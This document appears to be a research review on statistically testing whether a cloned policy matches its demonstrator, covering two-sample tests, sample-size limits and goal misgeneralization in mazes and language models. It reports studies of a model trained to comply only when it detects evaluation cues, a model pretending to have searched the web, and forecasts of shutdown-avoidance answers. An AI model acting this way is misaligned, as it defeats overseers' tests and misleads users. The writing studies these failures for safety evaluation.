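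Reducing each action to a single number loses information. Two different routes may have the same probability, and a test based on probability can't distinguish them. Pooling the ranks also allows errors to cancel. If u is always below ½ in one half of the situations and always above ½ in the other half, the pooled values can look uniform. Testing groups of similar situations separately would reveal this, but the samples would be smaller.

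Karvonen and colleagues compare two language models much more strictly by giving both the same random seed. More than 98% of the tokens then match exactly, so deviations are easy to notice. A human demonstrator has no random seed, so this method works only when the reference is a program.

### Demonstrations the policy has already seen

All these guarantees require the demonstrations to be independent of the policy. Training on the pair (s, a) adjusts the policy's behavior in s to match a, so the policy's action b depends on a even if the policy would behave exactly like the demonstrator in new situations.

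The result can be a miss or a false alarm. If the policy has memorized its training data and repeats each recorded action, a and b are always the same, and the swap test will never reject. Suppose instead that a demonstrator chooses evenly between left and right, and the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever action it saw in training. The demonstrated action then always has the higher score. The policy draws the other action a tenth of the time, and only those draws rank below the demonstrated one, so u is rarely less than 0.1, and the rank test will reject with enough data. This could be a false alarm, because the policy might still choose evenly at junctions it has never seen.

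The tester must therefore set demonstrations aside before training. For driving data, these should be whole journeys, since a test frame may be almost identical to a training frame from just before it in the same journey. Demonstrations that the developer used to decide when to stop training are not independent either.

### Steps that influence later steps

In a journey, each action affects the next situation. If the demonstrator turned left at a junction, the next recorded situation is the left-hand corridor. Swapping the labels at the junction gives a record in which the demonstrator turned right and then was in the left-hand corridor. The argument for swapping fails here because it requires the swapped sequence to be as likely as the real one, and the swapped sequence is impossible.

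The notation shows where this happens. If the policy chooses an action b_t at every recorded situation s_t, each step of a journey contributes the factor

π_E(a_t|s_t) · π(b_t|s_t) · P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

where P is the probability of the next situation. Under H₀, swapping a_t and b_t leaves the product of the first two terms unchanged, but P depends on which action the demonstrator actually took.

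A classifier that sees several consecutive steps could use this. At a junction where the demonstrator and the policy each choose evenly between two turns, the demonstrator's turn always matches the next view, but the policy's matches it only half the time. The classifier would identify the demonstrator, and the test would reject H₀ even though the two policies are identical. If the statistic compares actions only within their own situations, the problem is usually smaller, but the test is no longer exact.

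One solution is to use only one randomly chosen step from each journey. The swap test is then valid, but 1,000 frames from 10 journeys provide only 10 pairs. Alternatively, the tester can let the policy make its own journeys from the same starting points, then swap or shuffle whole journeys. This requires a simulator or a safe place to drive. It also compares whole journeys instead of individual actions, and small differences in actions can add up over a journey.

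The betting test can use every step of the recorded journey. At each step, the bettor sees the situation s_t and everything that came before, then bets on how the demonstrated action will differ from the policy's. Under H₀ both actions have the same distribution given s_t, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The test remains valid when demonstrated actions influence later situations, because the bettor sees each new situation before placing the next bet. The bettor can also bet differently in mazes with red doors than in mazes with blue doors.

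This guarantee assumes that s_t contains everything relevant that the demonstrator knows. A driver may slow down because a child disappeared behind a parked van ten seconds ago. If s_t is a single camera image that doesn't show the child, a bettor who remembers the child could make money even if the policy brakes as often as the driver does in such images. The tester can avoid this by including the recent past in s_t.

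### When only records exist

Sometimes the tester can't query either source. A company may have logs from a policy it has since deleted, or it may want to measure how much two human experts differ to set a tolerance. The hardness theorem then applies, so the tester has to rely on assumptions. Statisticians developed the following tests for other purposes and tried them on simulations and on data such as diamond prices and a clinical trial.

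A simple approach is to pool all the records and label each with its source. Under H₀, the label is then independent of the action given the situation, and many tests of such conditional independence already exist. These tests assume that the number of records from each source is random, but here it is fixed. Lee and colleagues solve this by drawing the number from a binomial distribution and discarding the surplus records. With 2,000 records from each source, this leaves 3,785 of the 4,000.

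The correction can greatly change the false alarm rate. In one simulation where H₀ was true, a fast kernel-based test called RCIT raised false alarms in 50% of runs without the correction and in 4.8% with it. But the same correction increased the rate for another test, which uses random forests, from about 4% to 28%. The tester also has to trust the assumptions of the chosen independence test. A popular test, the generalized covariance measure, predicts both the action and the label from the situation and checks whether the errors are correlated, so it may miss differences that don't affect the average action. When two simulated sources differed mainly in their variability, it rejected H₀ in only about 4% of runs, compared with 98% for RCIT.

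Another approach is to weight the records so that the situations match. In the example with 1% and 20% moved cheese, each of the mouse's mazes with moved cheese gets a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. The tester can then use a weighted version of MMD or a classifier test. In practice, the tester has to estimate the weights from the data, and the method requires them to be accurate and not too large.

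Lee and colleagues tested this with situations described by ten numbers. When the ratio of the two input distributions had no upper limit, a weighted MMD test detected a difference in only 9% of runs with a sample size of 2,000. When they restricted both sources to a small common region, which limits the ratio, the test detected the difference every time. Poor estimates of the weights can also cause false alarms. On superconductor data with 81 features, several weighted tests rejected a true H₀ too often when the ratios were estimated with a simple linear model. A more flexible model reduced the problem considerably.

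Hu and Lei combine weights with ranks. They score each record by how much more likely its action is under one source than under the other, given the situation, and use these scores to rank records from one source among those from the other. If situations have the same distribution in both sources, each rank is exactly uniform under H₀. Otherwise, they weight the records first. The test needs good estimates of two ratios, one for situations and one for actions, and must set aside part of the data to obtain them. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, this was a disadvantage when actions varied widely within each situation.

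*A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) compares actions from nearby situations using a version of energy distance, instead of estimating ratios. It obtains the null distribution by giving each situation a new action drawn from its neighbors in the pooled data. This assumes that the distributions change smoothly with the situation. The test works best when a few numbers can describe each situation, unlike a camera image, which has thousands of dimensions. With four or more dimensions, the bias from treating neighbors as identical is no longer negligible.

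Two recent tests use neural networks to avoid searching for neighbors. In *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a generator on each source and use it to produce actions in the other source's situations. They compare the real actions with the generated ones in both sets of situations and multiply the two differences. Under H₀, this largely cancels the effect of imperfect generators, provided their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), meaning that sixteen times as much data must more than halve the error.

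Zhu and Zhao use flow matching, which trains a generator to move random noise gradually toward the data. The movement is the same for two sources if and only if their action distributions are the same, so they can compare the movements without generating any actions. They fit one network that predicts the movement for the pooled data and another that predicts which source a record came from. Under H₀, the product of the two networks' prediction errors averages zero for every input. The test requires smooth movements and shared support. The product of the networks' estimation errors must also shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so one network can be less accurate if the other is more accurate.

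The method of Gao, Huang and colleagues can miss goal misgeneralization because a generator trained on demonstrations is itself a behavior clone and may learn the same proxy goal as the policy. Suppose the generator that stands in for the demonstrator also goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Its actions will then match the mouse's logs in every maze, so one of the two differences will be zero, and so will their product. The other difference, between the real demonstrations and a generator trained on the mouse's logs, could still be nonzero, but multiplying it by zero would hide it.

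## How much data does the comparison need?

A valid test limits false alarms at any sample size, but detecting a real difference may take far more data than a developer has. One common reason is that recorded actions may have many dimensions, and random variation in most of them can hide a change in a few. Another is that the policy may differ from the demonstrator on only a few inputs, which a small sample may not contain.

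### Many dimensions

A robot arm with seven joints, recorded 100 times a second, produces 700 numbers for each second of movement. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that kernel and distance tests get worse at detecting differences as the number of dimensions grows, contrary to what many researchers believed. They trace the belief partly to a theorem that the error in estimating squared MMD shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, in any number of dimensions. Even with a small error, a test can miss a real difference if squared MMD itself is tiny.

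Suppose the demonstrator's actions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, and the policy's actions follow the same distribution with its mean shifted by a distance Δ. For a Gaussian kernel of width γ, Reddi and colleagues show that

MMD² ≈ Δ² / ( γ² · (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1) )

The kernel width γ is usually set to the median distance between observations, which grows in proportion to σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation in each dimension and d is the number of dimensions. With γ = σ√d, a shift of size Δ gives a squared MMD of roughly Δ²/(2.7·σ²·(d + 2)). For a shift of one standard deviation, squared MMD falls from about 0.03 in 10 dimensions to about 0.0004 in 1,000. With a much narrower kernel, it falls exponentially with d. The random variation in the estimate falls only as 1/√d, so the shift becomes harder to distinguish from noise as dimensions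 are added.

Earlier simulations often missed this because of how the experimenters added dimensions. Suppose the demonstrator's mean is at the origin. If the policy's mean is at (1, 0, 0, …, 0), each new dimension adds only noise, but if it is at (1, 1, 1, …, 1), each new dimension also adds another difference to find. Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate in one paper and found that power fell very slowly. Several of the same researchers shifted only one coordinate in another paper and found that power fell fast, and neither paper gives a reason for its choice.

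Reddi and colleagues call a series of alternatives "fair" if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension grows. They chose this divergence because it limits how well any test can tell two distributions apart. When σ is 1, the divergence is ½ for a shift in one coordinate and d/2 for a shift in all of them, so shifting every coordinate makes the problem artificially easier as d grows. Against fair alternatives, MMD lost power polynomially with dimension at every kernel width they tried, whether the distributions differed in mean or in variance. A related distance-based test of independence also lost power. Fair alternatives seem more realistic for a policy, because a robot's error in moving one joint doesn't grow when engineers add sensors to the other joints.

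The later paper by Ramdas and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the cost in data. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the two sources differ by a small shift in mean, the power of MMD or energy distance at a significance level of 0.05 is approximately

Φ( n·Ψ²/√(8d) − 1.645 )

where n is the number of observations from each source and Ψ = Δ/σ. To keep the power constant, n has to grow as √d. For a shift of half a standard deviation and a power of 80%, their more exact formula gives about 310 observations from each source in 100 dimensions and about 2,850 in 10,000. They prove that no test can do better in this setting without knowing the direction of the shift. A tester who knew which coordinate had shifted could ignore the others and would need only about 60.

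A shift in mean is the easiest kind of difference to find. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, study which other differences MMD and energy distance can detect. They describe distributions by their moments. The first moments are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher moments describe features such as lopsidedness and heavy tails. What the tests can detect depends on how fast the total number of observations, N, grows with the dimension:

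| N grows more slowly than | The tests mainly detect differences in |
|---|---|
| √d | means and total variance |
| d^1.5 | means, variances and covariances |
| d^3.5 | the first four moments |

For d = 100, these three rates come to 10, 1,000 and 10 million. They show how quickly the amount of data needed grows, but they aren't exact thresholds. For example, a driver might slow down when steering sharply, while a policy slows down just as often and as much, but at other moments. Speed and steering each have the right mean and variance, and only their covariance is wrong. With many other recorded signals and a small sample, a kernel test would probably miss this.

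*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) gives an extreme example in which two distributions occupy alternate corners of a cube, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The difference appears only when all the coordinates are considered together. In 16 dimensions, none of the kernels in the experiment detected it from 100 points per distribution. Each distribution covers 32,768 corners, so a sample of 100 leaves most of them empty.

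Real actions are often simpler than their recordings. Yan and Zhang assume that the data vary in a large number of directions, but a robot's joints tend to move together, and thousands of recorded positions in a maze may reflect only a handful of turns. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, Cheng and Xie (2021) study data that lie on or near a surface with few dimensions. They prove that a kernel test of suitable width is powerful once the squared difference between the two densities exceeds a multiple of

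n^(−2β/(k + 4β))

where k is the dimension of the surface and β, at most 2, measures how smooth the densities are. The number of recorded coordinates doesn't appear. With β = 2, halving the squared difference multiplies the sample size in this guarantee by about 6 if k is 2, and by 128 if k is 20. According to *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022), earlier work found that classifier tests with neural networks also depend on the dimension of the surface and not on the number of coordinates.

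### Few distinguishing inputs

Having few dimensions doesn't help if the policy rarely does anything different. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of familiar mazes, so δ = 0.001. The probability that n random mazes include no distinguishing maze is (1 − δ)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − δ) ≈ 3/δ

or about 3,000 mazes. If the demonstrator always goes to the cheese and the mouse always goes to the corner, one such maze settles the matter. The tester runs the mouse in the demonstrator's mazes, and a single mismatch refutes H₀, under which mismatches are impossible. If 3,000 mazes produce no mismatch, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the mouse differs from the demonstrator in fewer than about 0.1% of such mazes.

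But real demonstrators make mistakes. If the demonstrator takes a wrong turn in 1% of mazes, 3,000 mazes will contain about 30 mismatches from wrong turns and about 3 from the mouse's different goal. The number of wrong turns typically varies by 5 or so from one sample to the next, so three extra mismatches could easily be due to chance.

The problem is worse when behavior is random everywhere. Let A be the distribution of the demonstrator's actions in distinguishing inputs, B the distribution of the policy's actions there, and C the distribution they share in all other inputs. If the tester pools actions from all inputs, the two distributions are

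P = (1 − δ)·C + δ·A and Q = (1 − δ)·C + δ·B

The shared part cancels in the comparison, which leaves

MMD²(P, Q) = δ² · MMD²(A, B)

When the null hypothesis is true, random variation in the estimate of squared MMD shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size. To detect a true MMD of δ, the tester needs δ² to exceed some multiple of 1/n, so n has to grow as 1/δ².

Suppose the demonstrator and the mouse both go left half the time in ordinary mazes, but in distinguishing mazes the demonstrator always goes left and the mouse always goes right. Their overall rates of going left then differ by δ. A test with 95% power needs about 6.5/δ² runs of each, or 6.5 million runs of each when δ = 0.1%.

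Comparing actions within each situation doesn't necessarily solve this. The nearest-neighbor statistic described earlier averages squared MMD over situations, so its expected value shrinks only in proportion to δ. But with a fixed number of neighbors, its random variation shrinks as 1/√n, so the required sample size again grows as 1/δ².

The comparison needs far fewer runs if the policy does something the demonstrator never does, such as turning back halfway, and the tester counts that action separately. If the action occurs in six of the policy's runs and none of the demonstrator's, the p-value is about 0.03. About 10.5/δ runs of each are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least six such runs. The table shows roughly how many runs of each a tester needs for a 95% chance of detection in the three cases.

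| Behavior | δ = 10% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always act the same way in a given maze | 29 | 299 | 3,000 |
| The policy takes an action that the demonstrator never takes | 100 | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| The differing actions are also common in ordinary mazes | 640 | 65,000 | 6.5 million |

In the last case, a choice of inputs that doubled δ would cut the required sample to a quarter.

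A shift that is both rare and in high-dimensional data takes more observations to detect than either condition alone would require. In 10,000 dimensions, a shift of half a standard deviation required about 2,850 observations from each source. If the policy shows this shift in only 10% of inputs, the average shift is a tenth as large, and the formula from Ramdas and colleagues gives about 280,000 observations from each source.

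### Ignoring some differences to detect others

Testers can gain power by concentrating on certain kinds of difference, but they then become less likely to notice other kinds.

One approach is to learn the kernel from the data. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes splitting the data into a training part and a test part, using the training part to find the kernel with the largest ratio of squared MMD to its estimated random variation, and running the test with this kernel on the test part. This favors whatever difference is most visible in the training part. With 3,000 mazes, δ = 0.1% and an even split, the training half contains one or two distinguishing mazes. If the mouse also runs slightly closer to the walls than the demonstrator, the procedure will probably choose a kernel that detects that well.

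A tester can also discard part of the kernel. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) splits MMD into components along different directions and keeps only the leading ones. The test becomes more powerful if the difference lies in the leading components, because the discarded ones contribute mostly noise. If the difference lies elsewhere, the test does no better than rejecting H₀ at random. Even then, discarding components may lose little power, since the same noise also makes the full test weak against such differences.

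For images and text, testers often use an embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network calculates from each image or response. Embeddings reduce the dimension of the data, but the test can't detect anything that the network leaves out. An embedding from the policy's own network could be a particularly bad choice. If the CoinRun agent's features leave out the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suspected, a test on those features could miss the difference that matters.

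These methods don't make distinguishing inputs any more common. They can only reduce the noise from other inputs.

The most drastic reduction is to score each output on a single named trait, such as whether the mouse reached the cheese, so that each observation is a yes or a no. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this on a large scale with language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, though to estimate how often a model misbehaves rather than to compare it with demonstrations. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

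They also searched for kinds of misbehavior that were not on the list, and calculated how common a new kind had to be for them to be likely to find it. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, each new kind had to occur in at least 0.00286% of them, or about 20 expected cases. This assumes that the search finds everything that appears at least ten times. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

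Even with so much data, some estimates were far off. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which a larger sample would not have removed.

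If a tester can name the trait, they can also make it artificially common and correct for this afterwards. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, and sample from the altered model. They then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Using this method, called importance sampling, they matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

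The same prompt may usually get a safe response and occasionally a harmful one. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token, but when they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. A tester who draws one response per prompt would miss most of these cases. Importance sampling, which draws responses from a model altered to show a trait more often, requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes the trait. It also requires the tester to choose the trait in advance, so altering a model to flatter its users more often won't reveal that it is pursuing some other goal nobody has thought of.

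*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses rare inputs instead. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling loses precision when failures are rare, while deliberately searching for failures doesn't show how likely they are. Their method scores the responses to random prompts, keeps the most extreme ones, generates more prompts like those that led to them, and repeats the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models write extremely long responses. It relies on a score that rises gradually toward the failure, and its probabilities apply to artificial prompts, not to real use.

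### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

If a behavior is too rare to appear in testing, a developer might still be able to predict it from weaker signs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave over many thousands of queries from a test of as few as 100 queries. They don't compare the model with an expert, but their problem is similar to finding a policy's rare departures from its demonstrations.

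They start with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a random response to it shows the behavior in question. A query may get a harmless response every time in testing and still have an elicitation probability of 0.001. For each query they calculate a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is the elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the upper tail of these scores often follows a simple pattern. If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

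log(1/n) ≈ a·ψₙ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. The logarithm of 0.01 is two thirds of the logarithm of 0.001. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm by two thirds again. This gives a forecast probability above about 0.05 for one query in 10,000, and above about 0.13 for one in 100,000.

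In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of harmful information and calculated the probability that each query would elicit a specific harmful response. Their method, which is based on the tail of the scores, used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail-based method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer that a model is safe.

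They also forecast the probability that a model answering up to 500,000 queries, once each, would give at least one harmful response. This probability can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability, because many small risks add up.

Another experiment is closer to goal misgeneralization. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the fraction of system prompts that would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using only test sets in which none did. This fraction resembles δ because it is the share of inputs on which the model does the wrong thing. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Jones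 and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model acts in open-ended situations.

All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they can account for more queries but not for a new kind of query. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking forecasts for millions or billions of queries would have been too expensive. Since the line depends on only ten values, a different test set can give quite a different forecast.

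Extrapolation may not work for the mouse. Suppose the bad behavior is going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Its probability is 0 in every maze with the cheese in the corner and 1 in every other maze. If the test set contains no distinguishing mazes, the ten highest probabilities are all 0, as they would be for a mouse whose goal is the cheese, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The method works when a bad behavior has a small probability on many inputs and becomes gradually more likely on a few. A policy with a proxy goal may instead behave perfectly until the first distinguishing input and then do the wrong thing on every such input.

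## Can a policy with the wrong goal pass the test?

A policy with the wrong goal can pass the test. If its goal and the demonstrator's lead to the same behavior on every tested input, it passes as often as a perfect copy of the demonstrator would. If they lead to different behavior on a few of those inputs, the test has some chance of catching the policy, but ordinary training also pushes weakly toward correcting it.

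### Identical behavior gives identical data

Suppose the tester draws inputs s₁, …, sₙ from S and records the demonstrator's action aᵢ and the policy's action bᵢ for each. The probability of the whole record is

∏ᵢ d(sᵢ) · π_E(aᵢ|sᵢ) · π(bᵢ|sᵢ)

This formula depends on the policy only through its behavior on S. If π(·|s) = π_E(·|s) for every s in S, the records therefore have the same distribution as those of a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A test's decision depends only on the records, so the test rejects the policy with the same probability as it rejects the perfect copy. A valid test rejects a perfect copy with probability at most 0.05, so its power against the policy is also at most 0.05, whatever the policy does outside S.

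The proof holds for any statistic and any sample size, so a better kernel, a stronger classifier or a million more demonstrations won't help. It also covers policies that make their own journeys, as long as they never leave S, because each step then has the same probability under both policies. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the general principle for evaluations of language models: if two hypotheses about a model give the same distribution of observable data, no decision rule based on that data can tell them apart, even if they imply different behavior elsewhere.

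With δ = 0, the test therefore passes a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse equally often, at least 95% of the time. A tester who thought beforehand that the two goals were equally likely should still think so after a pass or a rejection, since false alarms are equally likely for both mice.

The same argument applies to a policy that can recognize when it is being tested. Every tested input then carries some sign of the test, and S leaves out inputs without that sign. Santos-Grueiro built an example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when a prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly under those signals but behaved differently without them. A tester could put the most revealing situations into S and still learn little about such a model if the sign of the test came with them.

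### A bound for rare distinguishing inputs

If δ is small but not zero, the proof needs only a small change. Imagine that the policy and the perfect copy share the same random choices on every input where they behave alike. Their records can then differ only if the sample contains a distinguishing input, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The test's power is therefore at most

0.05 + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

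With δ = 0.001 and 100 inputs, this is about 15%, however extreme the policy's behavior is on distinguishing inputs. The bound stops being useful at a few thousand inputs, when the sample probably contains a distinguishing input.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses this argument to limit how well anyone can predict a model's behavior after deployment from random test inputs. Let β be the share of distinguishing inputs in deployment and L the difference in average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, between distinguishing inputs and others. For any method of estimating the average loss in deployment, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

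¼ · β · L · (1 − δ)ⁿ

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of the tested mazes but in all the mazes the mouse meets later. After 100 tests, the tester has probably seen only mazes in which a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner both succeed. In deployment, the first always succeeds and the second always fails. Any estimate, based on the 100 tests, of how often the mouse will miss the cheese can therefore be wrong by at least 23 percentage points on average.

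### Close to optimal with the wrong goal

These bounds describe what a test can detect, but not whether training would produce such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this second question for policies that learn from reward. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C.

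This definition and the one based on actions can classify the same maze differently. If two equally short routes lead to cheese in the corner, the maze is non-distinguishing, even though the mouse and the demonstrator may take different routes. A maze is also non-distinguishing if the cheese is away from the corner but walled off, because no policy can get any reward there.

Their first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. The training tolerance ε is included because real training stops short of the optimum. If δ ≤ ε, at least one policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and gets a true return there that is more than βC below the best possible.

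The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every maze. In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes, which make up a share 1 − δ of the total, and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss is therefore at most δ, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes. For example, with δ = 0.01, C = 0.5 and only distinguishing mazes in deployment, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy can meet the training tolerance, but not that training will produce it.

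Behavior cloning is somewhat stricter because of its logarithmic penalty. If a policy departs from the demonstrator only in distinguishing mazes, where it gives the demonstrator's route a probability of q, the average divergence is δ · log(1/q). A tolerance of ε therefore allows any q down to

q = e^(−ε/δ)

When ε equals δ, the cloned mouse goes to the cheese at least 37% of the time in distinguishing mazes, whereas a mouse trained on reward could ignore the cheese completely. When ε is five times δ, the cloned mouse may go to the cheese less than 1% of the time.

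### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this in three environments, with the share of distinguishing levels set to 0%, 100%, and values from 0.001% to 10%. Two were the mazes with cheese in the corner and cheese on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them up to open chests, and only chests earn a reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under ordinary training, the mouse collected too many keys until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, the same threshold as in the corner maze.

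Below the threshold in each environment, the mice still earned high returns in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing levels, they scored well on the proxy goal rather than the intended one. Longer training helped only a little. In the dish maze with a share of 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most of the alternative methods were after 200 million.

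The dish maze also shows that the goal a network learns can depend on details of its input that don't show in its behavior in familiar mazes. The researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. When the cheese is on the dish, the shortest route to it is the same however many copies the network receives, so comparing routes in those mazes would not reveal which version of the network is riskier.

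The alternative methods try to minimize the policy's worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the policy trains on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is high wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes. A second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return under any distribution of the levels available to the adversary. When the policy can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level, so a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret has regret of at most ε in each one.

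Every regret-based method found the cheese reliably in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, but it required the best possible return in each level, which the researchers calculated with a path-finding algorithm. When the same method estimated the best return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. High returns were rare in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the regret there.

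When the share of distinguishing levels is zero, an adversary that can only replay or slightly alter familiar levels has none to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues still got good results in this case by letting the adversary move the cheese. All these methods also need a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, which a developer with only demonstrations doesn't have.

### One hundred copies of BERT

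Before these maze experiments, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar problem in language. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the random initial weights of a small classifier on top.

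On 9,815 new sentence pairs like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested whether the copies relied on a simple shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies anything made from its own words. The shortcut fails when subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have scored 50%. The copies were usually close to perfect on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer.

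Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) describes it as models with similar validation scores behaving differently on unseen data because of random initialization or the course of training. Underspecification includes goal misgeneralization, but also cases where a model is less competent than others in new situations.

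A grammar experiment comes closer to the case where δ = 0. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb. Both rules give the same answer for every question in the training data and the familiar test data. They differ on sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," where the simpler rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

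Every model scored 100% on the familiar test, across 50 random seeds per training set. The models also practiced copying other sentences, and the type of sentence strongly affected which rule they learned. With some mixtures, the rule depended on the random seed. Among runs whose behavior had settled, final accuracy on unambiguous questions was always 0% or 100%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports the same two clusters across 80 seeds, although in one mixture smaller models clustered around 70% instead.

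Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tried to identify in advance which runs would generalize well. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on combinations of cities from the Americas and elsewhere. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized well, about what random selection would give.

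Yang and Park also trained two poor models to copy the output probabilities of a good one. The divergence between the copy and the original fell from 0.06 to 0.03 in one case and from 0.10 to 0.02 in the other, but neither copy generalized any better after fine-tuning. When Yang and Park trained the poor models to copy the good model's internal representation instead, accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. A low score here means that the model calculates angles badly, not that it has a different goal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a copy that matches the original more closely on familiar data will also behave more like it elsewhere.

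### Does imperfect training leave traces?

One might reply that identical behavior is unrealistic because training is never perfect. A mouse that has learned to seek the corner will differ slightly from the demonstrator even in familiar mazes, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference.

This is right when the two goals require different actions on some familiar inputs, and there may be more of these inputs than the tester realizes. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner, but the demonstrator can't see that far and looks into side passages on the way. A mouse that seeks the corner has no reason to make these detours, so δ was never zero, and their absence is a useful clue that the mouse has learned the wrong goal.

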